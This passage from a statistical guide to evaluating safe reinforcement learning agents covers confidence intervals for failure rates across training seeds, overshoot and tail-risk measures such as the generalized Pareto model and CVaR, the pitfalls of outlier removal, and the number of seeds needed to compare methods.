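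The interval's upper end depends heavily on the relative spread, which is the standard deviation of the agents' true rates divided by their average. If we fix the relative spread at 0.5 instead of estimating it, the interval shrinks to between 1.5% and 5.9%. Fixing it at 1 gives 1.2% to 9.4%.

A hierarchical Bayesian model uses the same two unknowns but gives each a prior. It averages over possible spreads, giving more weight to those that fit both the prior and the data. Data from dozens of seeds would largely determine the spread, but with only five, a prior that favours a small spread between agents can lower the interval's upper end by several points.

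As with a single agent, the prior matters most when there are no failures. Suppose all five agents had completed their 100 episodes safely. The 95% upper bound on the method's average failure rate would then depend on what we assume about its agents:

| Assumption about the agents | Upper bound on the average |
|---|---|
| All have the same failure rate | 0.6% |
| Rates vary, with a relative spread of about 1 | 0.8% |
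| Each is either perfectly safe or fails 9% of the time | 4.1% |
| Each is either perfectly safe or always fails | 45% |

Five perfect records fit all four assumptions, so we cannot use the data to choose between them. A Bayesian model would still give a single bound, but the prior would largely determine it.

The intervals for the example are:

| Method | 95% interval for the training method |
|---|---|
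| Bootstrap over seeds | 0.8% to 6.2% |
| t interval | −1.4% to 7.4% |
| Wilson, effective sample size | 1.1% to 7.9% |
| Beta-binomial, profile likelihood | 1.1% to 10.5% |
| Wilson, Korn and Graubard's correction | 0.8% to 11.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson, same correction | 0.3% to 11.2% |

The upper ends of the intervals matter more than the lower ends in a safety evaluation. They range from 6% to 11%, and the choice between them depends on which methods achieve their nominal coverage.

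### Coverage in simulations

In a simulation, researchers know the true rate, so they can count how often each interval contains it. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) tested eight kinds of interval in 648 settings, with 10,000 samples in each. The true proportions were about 5%, 10% or 30%. Each sample contained 30 to 280 people in clusters of up to seven, and the intraclass correlation ranged from almost zero to 0.25.

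The Wald interval had poor coverage even with the true effective sample size. The other intervals rarely fell far below nominal coverage with the true value, but all of them could with an estimated one, especially when the sample contained few positive cases. The main weakness was therefore the estimated design effect rather than the interval formula.

The same team reached a similar conclusion in an earlier simulation, *Coverage Properties of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*. Its estimates were so unstable that the researchers kept the effective sample size between 5 and twice the actual sample size "to avoid absurdities".

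In the later study, Franco and colleagues improved coverage by assuming a single intraclass correlation for all four strata of the population. This assumption made the estimated effective sample size somewhat biased but much less variable, and it worked slightly better than a correction almost identical to Korn and Graubard's. With clusters of seven and a correlation of 0.25, the Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage still fell short of 95%, though by no more than 1.5 points. A team that tests a method on several tasks could likewise estimate one correlation from all of them, if seeds plausibly matter about equally on each.

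Franco and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, and Clopper–Pearson intervals only when caution is the top priority. They left out samples with an estimated variance of zero, so their results do not cover evaluations in which no agent fails.

The simulations by Saha and colleagues are closer to the seed problem because they generated the data from a beta-binomial model. They used between 19 and 100 clusters, with sizes taken from animal experiments. The table gives their results for a true rate of 5% and 19 clusters containing 133 individuals in total.

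| Interval | Coverage, correlation 0.1 | Coverage, correlation 0.5 | Average width, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, adjusted for clusters | 95.9% | 95.4% | 17.9 points |
| Profile likelihood | 95.7% | 94.7% | 16.6 points |
| Clopper–Pearson, modified for surveys | 98.9% | 99.2% | 19.9 points |

These are good results for such a low rate. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is about 4.4, close to the 4.3 in the invented example. But the profile likelihood assumes the same model that generated the data, and real agents, such as the unevenly spread reactor policies, may not follow that model.

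For smaller samples, Short (2019), in *Confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for a single proportion*, added a continuity correction, a small adjustment for counts being whole numbers, to the Wilson interval for clustered data. In simulations with at least five measurements per cluster, the corrected interval's coverage at small sample sizes was closer to the stated level than that of existing methods. *Accurate Confidence Intervals for Proportion in Studies With Clustered Binary Outcome* (2020) considers exact one-sided intervals, which improve coverage for small samples and for rates near zero but require a lot of computation.

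The smallest designs in the two large simulation studies had about 10 and 19 clusters, so neither study directly supports any interval for five seeds. The corrected Wilson interval is a reasonable choice in that range because it allows for both the low rate and the poorly known design effect. But no formula can make up for a kind of agent missing from the sample. Anyone reporting an interval should also publish the failure count of every seed.

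### Averages that leave out the worst agent

One agent can dominate the average, but a summary that is less sensitive to extremes can hide an agent that fails often. In the example, the average failure percentage is 3%, while the interquartile mean and the median are both 2%. If seed 3 had failed in 90 of its 100 episodes instead of 9, the average would have risen to 19.2%, but the other two figures would still be 2%.

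For rewards, this insensitivity is often useful. Score scales can differ greatly between games, and one enormous score can make a mediocre method look excellent. The median and interquartile mean also vary less from study to study when a few runs are extreme.

Failure rates can't exceed 100%, which limits how much an extreme value can distort the average. The extreme value may also be the most important result of the study. The median is especially uninformative when failure rates are low, because it is zero whenever more than half of the agents complete their evaluation without a failure.

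The choice of average is less clear-cut for counts of falls during training. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated walking robots with a backup controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. Over ten seeds per task, this method had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls on three robots than the standard method, PPO. A fall count has no fixed maximum, unlike a percentage, so a single run in which the robot never learns to stand could account for most of the falls in a study. Someone who wants to know which method usually learns with fewer falls could reasonably use the interquartile mean, which would largely ignore such a run. But *SafeExplorer* counts falls because each one can damage a real robot. A laboratory's repair bill depends on the total, so the ordinary average is the right figure for that purpose, even if it is imprecise.

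Robust summaries stay close to the ordinary average when there are no rare extremes. For the 20 reactor policies, the average is 8.4%, the median 8.0% and the interquartile mean 8.8%. Reporting both the average and a robust summary is an easy check, since a large gap between them means that a few agents account for much of the risk.

### The probability that the next seed is bad

A developer may want to know how often training produces an unacceptable agent, rather than an average. Suppose an agent is "bad" if its failure rate exceeds some limit, and each agent has been tested on enough episodes to be sure whether it does. Each seed is then one yes-or-no trial, so the methods used for counts of failed episodes also apply to counts of bad seeds.

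If none of the seeds is bad, the bounds on the share of bad agents are:

| Seeds, none bad | One-sided 95% upper bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 52% |
| 10 | 26% | 31% |
| 20 | 14% | 17% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |

Even when all 50 agents tested are good, the result is compatible with a true rate of about one bad agent in 14. Running more episodes per agent doesn't change these bounds.

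Daneshmand and colleagues' results on Ant, a four-legged robot, show how to read the table. Their method reached the required level of reward on all ten seeds, while five rival methods did not reach it on any. This is strong evidence that their method is better on that task, but only weak evidence that it is reliable, since up to 26% of future training runs could still fall short.

The bounds are wide for common problems too. Eight of the 20 reactor policies failed in more than 12% of episodes. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of such policies runs from 19% to 64%.

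### Guarantees with two levels of uncertainty

In practice the number of episodes is limited, so it may be unclear whether a given agent is bad. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, deal with a problem of the same form. They have a single trained agent that must handle many tasks, such as walking with different body weights, and want to guarantee how it will perform on a task it has not yet met. Their procedure has four steps:

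1. Draw *n* tasks at random and run the agent repeatedly on each.
2. For each task, calculate a lower confidence bound on the agent's average performance. Each bound has a probability of at most *β* of being too high.
3. Count the tasks whose bound is below the required level.
4. Use this count to calculate *ε*, the largest plausible share of all tasks on which the agent misses the required level. The result holds with confidence 1 − *δ*.

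If every task's bound meets the requirement, the strictest version of their equation reduces to

(1 − *ε*)^*n* = *δ*/(*n* + 1) − [1 − (1 − *β*)^*n*]

The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the *n* bounds is wrong. Dividing *δ* by *n* + 1 corrects for choosing, after seeing the results, how many of the bounds have to be right.

The mathematics requires only that the tasks are independent draws from one source and that the runs within each task are independent. Agents trained with different seeds satisfy the first condition, so we can replace tasks with agents and performance with the share of safe episodes.

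If the limit on an agent's failure rate in the invented example is 25%, with *β* = 0.0001 and *δ* = 0.05, all five agents pass, because the worst, seed 3, has an upper bound of about 24%. The equation becomes (1 − *ε*)⁵ = 0.0078, which gives *ε* = 62%. The resulting guarantee, that at least 38% of newly trained agents would fail in no more than 25% of their episodes, is valid but far too weak to be useful.

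For a single limit fixed in advance, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. An agent whose true failure rate is above the limit passes with probability at most *β*. If a share *ε* of all agents has a true failure rate above the limit, at least *ε*(1 − *β*) of all agents will not pass. Dividing the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share that don't pass by 1 − *β* therefore gives an upper bound on *ε*. With the same limit and *β* as before, this bound is 45% instead of 62%.

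It also allows ordinary 95% bounds for the individual agents, so the limit can be stricter. With a limit of 16%, all five agents pass and the share of bad agents is at most 47%. With a limit of 10%, seed 3 doesn't pass and the bound on that share rises to 69%.

Either version of the guarantee can fail for practical reasons. If a team discards a training run that looks broken, the remaining agents are no longer a fair sample of what the method produces. Choosing the limit after seeing the results can also invalidate the guarantee. And if all the agents face the same few obstacle layouts, the guarantee covers only those layouts.

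Schnitzer and colleagues also explain why they do not guarantee the outcome of the next episode. Standard bounds for that outcome need independent observations, and repeated runs on one task are not independent. A strict analysis could therefore use only one run per task. For seeds, that would mean using one episode per agent and discarding 495 of the 500 episodes in the example. An interval based on the effective sample size uses all 500, but its coverage is only approximate.

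The main obstacle to using such guarantees for seeds is that each seed requires a new training run. Schnitzer and colleagues used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each in a simple grid world, where they could create another task by changing the probability that the agent slips. Their guarantees were close to the true values. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of new agents meet a limit, a developer using the simpler argument with 95% bounds would need 62 agents, all of which would have to pass. The paper's equation would require about 160.

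## Mean overshoot and its uncertainty

If two agents each exceed their limit in 3% of episodes, one by 1 and the other by 27, they have the same failure percentage but different mean overshoots. Mean overshoot is harder to estimate than the failure percentage because safe episodes contribute nothing to it. In the invented example, only 15 of the 500 episodes contribute, and one of them makes up 45% of the total overshoot.

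### Peak, average and summed overshoot

So far, an episode's overshoot has meant its peak, the largest excess over the threshold. Researchers can also add up the excess over time or average it, and these choices can rank episodes in opposite orders. The table compares the earlier speeding robot, which had a limit of 10, with two more invented episodes of 20 steps.

| Episode | Peak | Average over unsafe steps | Average over all steps | Sum |
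|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six unsafe steps, up to 14 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.65 | 13 |
| One step at 16, the rest safe | 6 | 6 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Every step at 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The episode with a single step at 16 is the worst by peak and the mildest by sum. Which ranking is right depends on how the harm arises. The peak is the right measure if a gearbox breaks above a certain speed, but something closer to the sum is better for a motor that slowly overheats.

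Recording the simulation twice as often roughly doubles the sum. Multiplying each excess by the length of a time step corrects for this. The average over all steps shrinks if the episode continues safely for longer. The average over unsafe steps can rise when the agent improves. For example, if the first robot avoided its two steps at 11, this average would rise from 2.2 to 2.75, although the sum would fall from 13 to 11.

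The robot speed tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used have binary costs, which do not record by how much the robot exceeded the speed limit. The amount by which an episode's total cost exceeds the budget of 25 therefore depends only on how long the robot was speeding.

### Fifteen values, not five hundred

The 15 overshoots have a standard deviation of 6.5, so the standard error of their mean is 6.5/√15, or 1.7. The 95% t interval uses a multiplier of 2.14 for 15 observations and runs from 0.4 to 7.6. Dividing by √500 instead would give a standard error of 0.29 and an interval that is far too narrow.

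Even the wide interval is unreliable. Suppose one failure in 15 has an overshoot of 27 in the long run, and the rest resemble the other 14 in the example. The true mean overshoot is then 4.0. An evaluation with 15 failures has a 36% chance of containing no overshoot of 27. In that case, the sample mean would be about 2.4 and the interval would run from roughly 1.6 to 3.1, which excludes the true mean. The nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true mean less than two-thirds of the time.

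The median overshoot is 2 with or without the value of 27, so it is a stable description of an ordinary failure, but it does not show how large the worst failures are.

Expected excess is uncertain both because the number of failures varies and because their sizes do. For *k* failures with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and a low failure rate, its relative standard error is approximately

√((1 + (*s*/*m*)²) / *k*)

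The 1 comes from variation in the number of failures, and (*s*/*m*)² comes from variation in their sizes. In the example (*s*/*m*)² is 2.6, so most of the uncertainty comes from the sizes, and the relative standard error is about 50%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 360 failures, or 12,000 episodes at a failure rate of 3%. Estimating the failure percentage with the same relative error took only 3,200 episodes.

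These calculations treat all the episodes as independent. For a claim about the training method, the observations are the five agents' expected excesses (0.03, 0, 0.45, 0.02 and 0.10). The standard error of their average is 0.084 instead of 0.057, and the t interval runs from −0.11 to 0.35.

### Pooled and seed-averaged means

The mean overshoot of 4.0 pools all 15 failures. A researcher could also calculate a mean for each agent first, which gives 1.5, 5.0, 2.0 and 3.3 for seeds 1, 3, 4 and 5. Seed 2 had no failures, so it has no mean. The average of the other four means is 2.96.

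The pooled mean weights every failure equally, while the seed average gives equal weight to every agent that failed at least once, so the one failure from seed 4 counts as much as all nine from seed 3.

Medical researchers face the same choice when they assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three clusters of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100 people, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 per person and 3 per cluster. Both are correct answers to different questions. They differ because the effect depends on cluster size, a situation Kahan and colleagues call informative cluster size.

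In the invented example, every agent ran for 100 episodes, so pooling and averaging over seeds give the same failure percentage and the same expected excess. Only mean overshoot differs. It is calculated over failures alone, so each agent is a cluster whose size is its number of failures. Pooling therefore gives the most weight to the agent with the most failures, which also had the largest average overshoot. Using a mixed-effects model, a common tool for grouped data, may not resolve this. Kahan and colleagues show that these models can weight clusters in a way that matches neither average, and that collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

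The pooled mean is usually the better choice for safety, because multiplying it by the failure percentage gives the expected excess, 0.12. Using the seed average instead gives 0.03 × 2.96 = 0.089, which is too low. Counting seed 2 as zero is worse, because it lowers the seed average to 2.37 by mixing how often agents fail with how badly they fail.

Five seeds are also too few to show how grouping affects the precision of the pooled mean. The usual formula for clustered data takes each agent's total overshoot and subtracts the pooled mean of 4.0 for each of its failures, which gives −5, 0, 9, −2 and −2. The resulting standard error is 0.8, less than half the 1.7 found by treating the failures as independent. The smaller figure is an accident, because seed 3 happened to produce both the overshoot of 27 and eight mostly small ones that partly cancel it out.

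### How a safer agent can have a higher mean overshoot

In the earlier example, preventing every overshoot of 2 or less raised mean overshoot from 4.0 to 7.7. This is a selection effect, because the improvement changed which episodes the mean includes.

Preventing a failure raises the mean overshoot if that failure's overshoot was below the mean. When a few overshoots are very large, most failures are below the mean. In the example 11 of the 15 are, so an improvement that prevented failures at random would usually raise the mean overshoot and make the agent look worse.

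A worse method can also have a lower mean overshoot. Suppose a method kept the original 15 failures and added 85 more, each with an overshoot of 1. Its mean overshoot would be only 1.45. The table shows the share of the 500 episodes that exceed the threshold by more than a given amount.

| | Original method | Mild failures prevented | Mild failures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot above 0 | 3.0% | 1.2% | 20% |
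| Overshoot above 2 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Overshoot above 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Mean overshoot | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.45 |
| Expected excess | 0.12 | 0.092 | 0.29 |

Mean overshoot ranks the three methods in exactly the wrong order. It is only informative next to the failure percentage.

Expected excess ranks the methods correctly, but it gives 27 overshoots of 1 the same weight as one overshoot of 27, which may be unacceptable if large overshoots do disproportionate harm. The shares in the first three rows avoid this problem, because a method with lower shares at every level is safer however harm grows with overshoot size. Since the overshoots here are whole numbers, adding the shares above 0, above 1, above 2 and so on also gives the expected excess, 60/500 or 0.12.

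### A model for large overshoots

Extreme value theory offers a standard model for the size of an excess. Under mild conditions, as Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever distribution the original quantity has. The probability that an overshoot is larger than *x* is then

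(1 + *ξx*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* sets the general size of the overshoots, and the shape *ξ* determines how quickly large ones become rare. If *ξ* is negative, overshoots have a maximum, −*σ*/*ξ*, as in the pole-balancing task described earlier. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*x*/*σ*), the exponential distribution. If *ξ* is positive, overshoots have no maximum and very large ones are much more common.

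For *ξ* below 1, the mean overshoot is

*σ* / (1 − *ξ*)

Giles, Feng and Godwin (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Parameters of the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, state that the average of the *r*th power of the overshoot is finite only if *ξ* is below 1/*r*. The variance is therefore infinite once *ξ* reaches 1/2, and the mean is infinite once it reaches 1. A sample's mean and variance are always finite, but when the true variance is infinite, the standard error calculated from the sample does not measure the uncertainty of the mean.

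The table shows four versions of the model, all with a mean overshoot of 4.0.

| Shape *ξ* | Scale *σ* | Median overshoot | Failures with overshoot above 27 | Failures with overshoot above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 1 in 850 | practically none |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2.3 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 7,600 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 680 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 in 59 | 1 in 320 |

Two agents can have the same failure percentage and mean overshoot but differ greatly in how often they exceed the limit by 100.

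The shape *ξ* also determines how many failures are needed to estimate the mean to a given precision. For *ξ* below 1/2, the relative standard error from *k* failures is 1/√(*k*(1 − 2*ξ*)). An error of 10% requires 100 failures if *ξ* is 0, 200 if it is 0.25 and 1,000 if it is 0.45.

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, studied how such averages behave in practice using importance ratios, which are weights that correct for sampling from the wrong distribution. The mathematics of averaging is the same here. Averages were very stable when the estimated shape was below 1/3, and the error of a plain average grew considerably as the shape approached 1/2. In an example with infinite variance, plain averages still made big jumps after 100,000 draws. Above about 0.7, even their improved method converged too slowly to be practical.

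A simulated robot's speed is limited, so its overshoots must have a maximum. If that maximum is far larger than any overshoot in the data, the average can still be as unreliable at any realistic sample size as it would be with no maximum.

### What 15 points can tell about the shape

If the generalized Pareto model holds, raising the threshold by *v* leaves the shape unchanged and increases the scale to *σ* + *ξv*. The mean excess over the new threshold is (*σ* + *ξv*)/(1 − *ξ*), which is a straight line in *v*. It slopes upwards for a heavy tail, stays flat for an exponential one and slopes downwards if overshoots have a maximum. Statisticians plot the mean excess at several thresholds to check the model and get an idea of the shape. For the example, the calculation gives:

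| Threshold raised by | Failures left | Mean excess | Mean excess without the 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 11 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

The direction of the slope depends on one episode, which had an overshoot of 27. The tail looks heavy when all 15 failures are included, but without that episode overshoots appear to have a maximum not far above 5.

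Maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, gives a shape of about 0.27 and a scale of about 2.8. The large-sample standard error of the shape, (1 + *ξ*)/√*k*, is 0.33 here, so a rough 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 0.9. This interval includes tails with a maximum, exponential tails and tails with infinite variance.

The formula is probably too optimistic for so few points. Belzile and Davison suggest using at least about 20 and warn that the estimates can be badly biased in small samples. In simulations with a true shape of 0.2 and 50 points, Giles and colleagues found that maximum likelihood underestimated the shape by 26% on average, and the typical error was about as large as the shape itself. The bias roughly doubles when the sample halves, so it would be larger with 15 points. Underestimating the shape is dangerous because it makes extreme overshoots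 look rarer than they are.

The 15 points contain some information. One overshoot was 27, so if overshoot has a maximum, it is at least 27. There is also slight evidence that the tail may be heavier than exponential. If overshoots were exponential with a mean of 4.0, a group of 15 would include one above 27 only 1.7% of the time. That percentage somewhat overstates the evidence, because it was calculated only after seeing the 27. But telling a shape of 0.25 from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence would take about 100 failures, or more than 3,000 episodes at a failure rate of 3%.

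Another difficulty is that the model applies to high thresholds, whereas engineers choose safety limits for other reasons. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold. All of them involve the same trade-off, because a high threshold leaves too few points and a low one includes ordinary values that reveal little about the extremes.

The same problem arises when the model is part of the training method. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to episode costs during training and require a high quantile of the fitted distribution to stay within the limit. They use the average cost as the threshold for the fit, which is low by the standards of extreme value theory. Because a few extreme samples make the fit unstable, they add samples from earlier policies, multiplying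 each old cost by a ratio that reflects how the policy has changed. This kind of correction can give the right average cost, but rescaling individual costs also changes the shape of the tail that the model is meant to capture. The method reduced violations in their experiments, which is some evidence that a rough model of the tail is useful for training, but reporting the size of rare overshoots requires a more accurate model.

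### The average of the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average value of the worst episodes, taken as a stated fraction of the total. For the worst 10% of 100 episodes, it is the average of the ten highest values. Unlike mean overshoot, CVaR always averages the same share of episodes, so it has no selection effect and is defined even if no episode fails.

When fewer than 10% of episodes fail, however, the CVaR of the overshoot over the worst 10% gives no information beyond the expected excess. In the invented example, the worst 50 episodes are the 15 failures and 35 safe episodes that count as zero. Their average overshoot is 60/50, or 1.2, which is ten times the expected excess of 0.12. To learn more about the tail, researchers have to look at a smaller fraction. The worst 3% of episodes are the 15 failures, so their average is the mean overshoot, 4.0. The worst 1%,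 only five episodes, average 8.6.

The generalized Pareto model can replace the plain average of such a small group. If *q* is the overshoot at which the worst group begins, the model's CVaR is (*q* + *σ*)/(1 − *ξ*). With the fitted values, the worst 1% would average 8.8, close to the 8.6 observed. But raising the shape *ξ* by one standard error, to 0.6, would increase this estimate to 18. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) reports that a refined version of this approach can be considerably more accurate than the plain average when tails are heavy, but leaves the theory for light tails to future work.

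The start of the worst tenth of episodes, *q*, is easier to estimate than the average of that tenth, CVaR, because an extreme episode barely moves *q* but can move CVaR a long way. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives guaranteed error limits for both. The limits for *q* hold for any distribution, whereas those for CVaR hold only if the tail is not heavy.

CVaR is more informative when researchers apply it to the monitored quantity itself, because safe episodes then count at their actual values instead of zero. It also becomes a different kind of safety test, which an agent can pass despite exceeding the threshold in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming call an agent "tail-safe" if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the budget of 25. An agent with a cost of 60 in three of 100 episodes and zero in the rest would pass, since its ten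 worst episodes average 18, even though its failure percentage is 3% and its mean overshoot is 35.

### Tail costs in navigation and locomotion

Tetteh and Fleming first tested five standard training methods on three navigation tasks, in which a simulated robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the results over one to four training runs. They report results for nine combinations of method and task.

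None of the nine combinations of method and task was tail-safe. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine, the average cost of all episodes was also over the budget, so an evaluation based on average cost would have rejected them too. The exception was CPO on PointGoal1, which had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but a tail cost of 139.

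They then tried four stronger kinds of safety constraint in 38 training runs. Some tracked the agent's remaining budget, and others penalized the predicted worst outcomes directly. On PointGoal1, stricter settings made the agents nearly useless at the task without making their worst outcomes safe.

The main comparison added locomotion tasks, in which robots must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. It included OQ-SAC, a method that penalizes the worst predicted costs and deliberately explores promising but uncertain actions. The table gives the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. Each result comes from three seeds, except the OQ-SAC result on Walker2d, which comes from five.

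| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Locomotion* | | | |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 597 | 581 |
| Hopper | 1.0 | 97 | 18 |
| Ant | 0.9 | 6.1 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 10.7 | 6.8 | 54 |
| *Navigation* | | | |
| PointGoal2 | 358 | 475 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 397 | 245 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | 468 | 331 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | 204 | 76 | 396 |

Every locomotion task has at least one method with a tail cost well within the budget, and no navigation task does. OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for three locomotion tasks and on four of five seeds for Walker2d, where the fifth agent had a tail cost of 28.3. Simplified versions of OQ-SAC were also tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and so was SAC-Lagrangian in single runs trained with a budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25.

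Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when an agent can often be safe and successful in the same episode. All of the HalfCheetah episodes they examined for OQ-SAC were both safe and highly rewarded, compared with only 7% of episodes on PointButton1. Their explanation is plausible, since a robot can run just below a speed limit but may have no clear path through a field of hazards. But they acknowledge that other differences between the two groups of tasks could also explain the evidence.

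Each agent's tail cost is an average of just ten episodes, and most rows include only three agents. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC's tail cost of 204 has a standard deviation of 139 between seeds, so a 95% t interval would extend about 420 in either direction. The contrast between navigation and locomotion doesn't depend on that one result, because most of the other navigation costs are far over the budget and vary less. The ranking of methods within a task is much less certain than that contrast.

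The paper also reports that tail cost can reach 10.2 times the mean cost. The maximum possible ratio is 10, because the worst ten of 100 episodes cannot account for more than the total cost. The extra 0.2 must come from rounding the mean cost for PointPush1 to 20. A ratio this close to 10 means that nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes, so here too the tail cost is essentially just the mean multiplied by ten.

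A small experiment with one seed shows why the frequency and size of overshoots should be reported together. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, and 10% of episodes exceeded the budget of 25 with one hazard and 6% with two. The tail costs, which are the mean costs of the ten worst episodes, were 40.9 and 116.2. With one hazard, the ten worst episodes are the ten failures, so the mean overshoot is 40.9 − 25, or 15.9. With two hazards, the ten worst episodes cost 1,162 in total, and four of them were safe and so cost at most 25 each. The six failures therefore averaged between 177 and 194, which gives a mean overshoot of at least 152, about ten times as large as with one hazard even though failures were less frequent.

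### Removing outliers

An extreme episode can stretch a graph's axis until everything else is unreadable, so researchers sometimes remove such episodes before plotting. OmniSafe, a widely used software library for safe reinforcement learning, does this in two figures in its documentation's *Case Study*. The figures show the distribution of episode rewards and costs during training for several methods on four tasks. According to their captions, both cover five random seeds and leave out points more than three standard deviations away.

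For roughly bell-shaped data, this rule removes about one point in 370, but data on rare failures are not bell-shaped. In the invented example, applying the rule to the 15 overshoots sets a cutoff of 23.4 and removes only the 27, which lowers the mean from 4.0 to 2.4. The rule removes more overshoots when applied to all 500 episodes, with safe ones counted as zero, because the many zeros reduce the standard deviation to 1.28 and the cutoff to about 4.0. That is just low enough to remove both overshoots of 4 as well as the 5 and the 27.

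| | All episodes | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes | 15 of 500 | 11 of 496 |
| Failure percentage | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Mean overshoot | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Expected excess | 0.12 | 0.040 |

Running the same filter a second time would remove all 11 remaining failures, because the new cutoff would be 0.9.

The rule can even erase every failure in one pass. Suppose a share *p* of episodes has a cost of *c* and the rest have a cost of zero. The mean is *pc* and the standard deviation is *c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). A failed episode is more than three standard deviations above the mean if

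1 − *p* > 3√(*p*(1 − *p*))

which simplifies to *p* < 10%. An agent with ten such failures in 100 episodes would keep them all, and an agent with nine would appear to have a perfect record.

OmniSafe's costs come from whole training runs and vary much more than this, so its filter probably removes a smaller share of the violations. The filter still conflicts with the purpose of the figures, because the same page compares methods by their "extremes", meaning the largest constraint violation, and the filter removes the largest violations first.

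Leaving out an episode is reasonable if a specific fault affected it, such as a simulator error that sent a robot through the floor. The researchers should then describe the fault and give the results with and without that episode. If the only problem is that the graph is unreadable, a logarithmic axis or a note listing the values beyond the edge of the graph would solve it without discarding the worst failures.

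## Comparing two training methods at low failure rates

Suppose agents trained by one method fail in 4% of episodes on average, and agents trained by a newer method fail in 2%. Halving the failure rate would be a big improvement, but most studies are too small to detect it reliably.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

In a significance test, researchers start by assuming that the two methods have the same average failure rate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A study's power is its probability of finding a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

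For two individual agents with true failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent episodes that each agent needs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power to 80%. For failure rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 episodes per agent. Over that many episodes, the agents would fail about 23 and 46 times, respectively.

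Comparing training methods takes more episodes, because episodes from the same agent are not independent. With the design effect of 4.3 from the invented example, each method needs about 4,900 episodes, or 49 seeds with 100 episodes each. Even with unlimited episodes per seed, each method would still need about 38 seeds.

Most studies use three to five seeds. *CAPSULE*, for example, compares violation counts averaged over five. With five seeds per method and 100 episodes per seed, a t-test would detect the drop in failure rate from 4% to 2% only about one time in eight.

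Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning have the same problem. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a formula for the number of seeds per method:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*σ*² / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of scores between seeds. Verma measured a *σ* of about 5 percentage points, so detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes about 99. (A table in the book also gives 16 seeds for a 5-point gain, although its caption describes that gain as defensible with three.) The same formula fits the failure-rate example, where *σ* is about 3.5 points with 100 episodes per seed, so detecting a 2-point difference takes 49 seeds.

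The formula works only with the spread between separate training runs. Verma warns against instead using the variation between checkpoints, which are saved versions of an agent from a single run.

### Fisher's exact test on pooled episodes

Suppose researchers train five more agents with a new method, using the same five seeds as in the invented example. Each agent again runs for 100 episodes.

| Training seed | Failures, old method | Failures, new method | Difference |
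|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 15 of 500 | 4 of 500 | 11 |

Fisher's exact test is a common way to compare two small counts. Given 19 failures in total, it calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as 15 to 4. The p-value is 0.018, which looks like good evidence for the new method.

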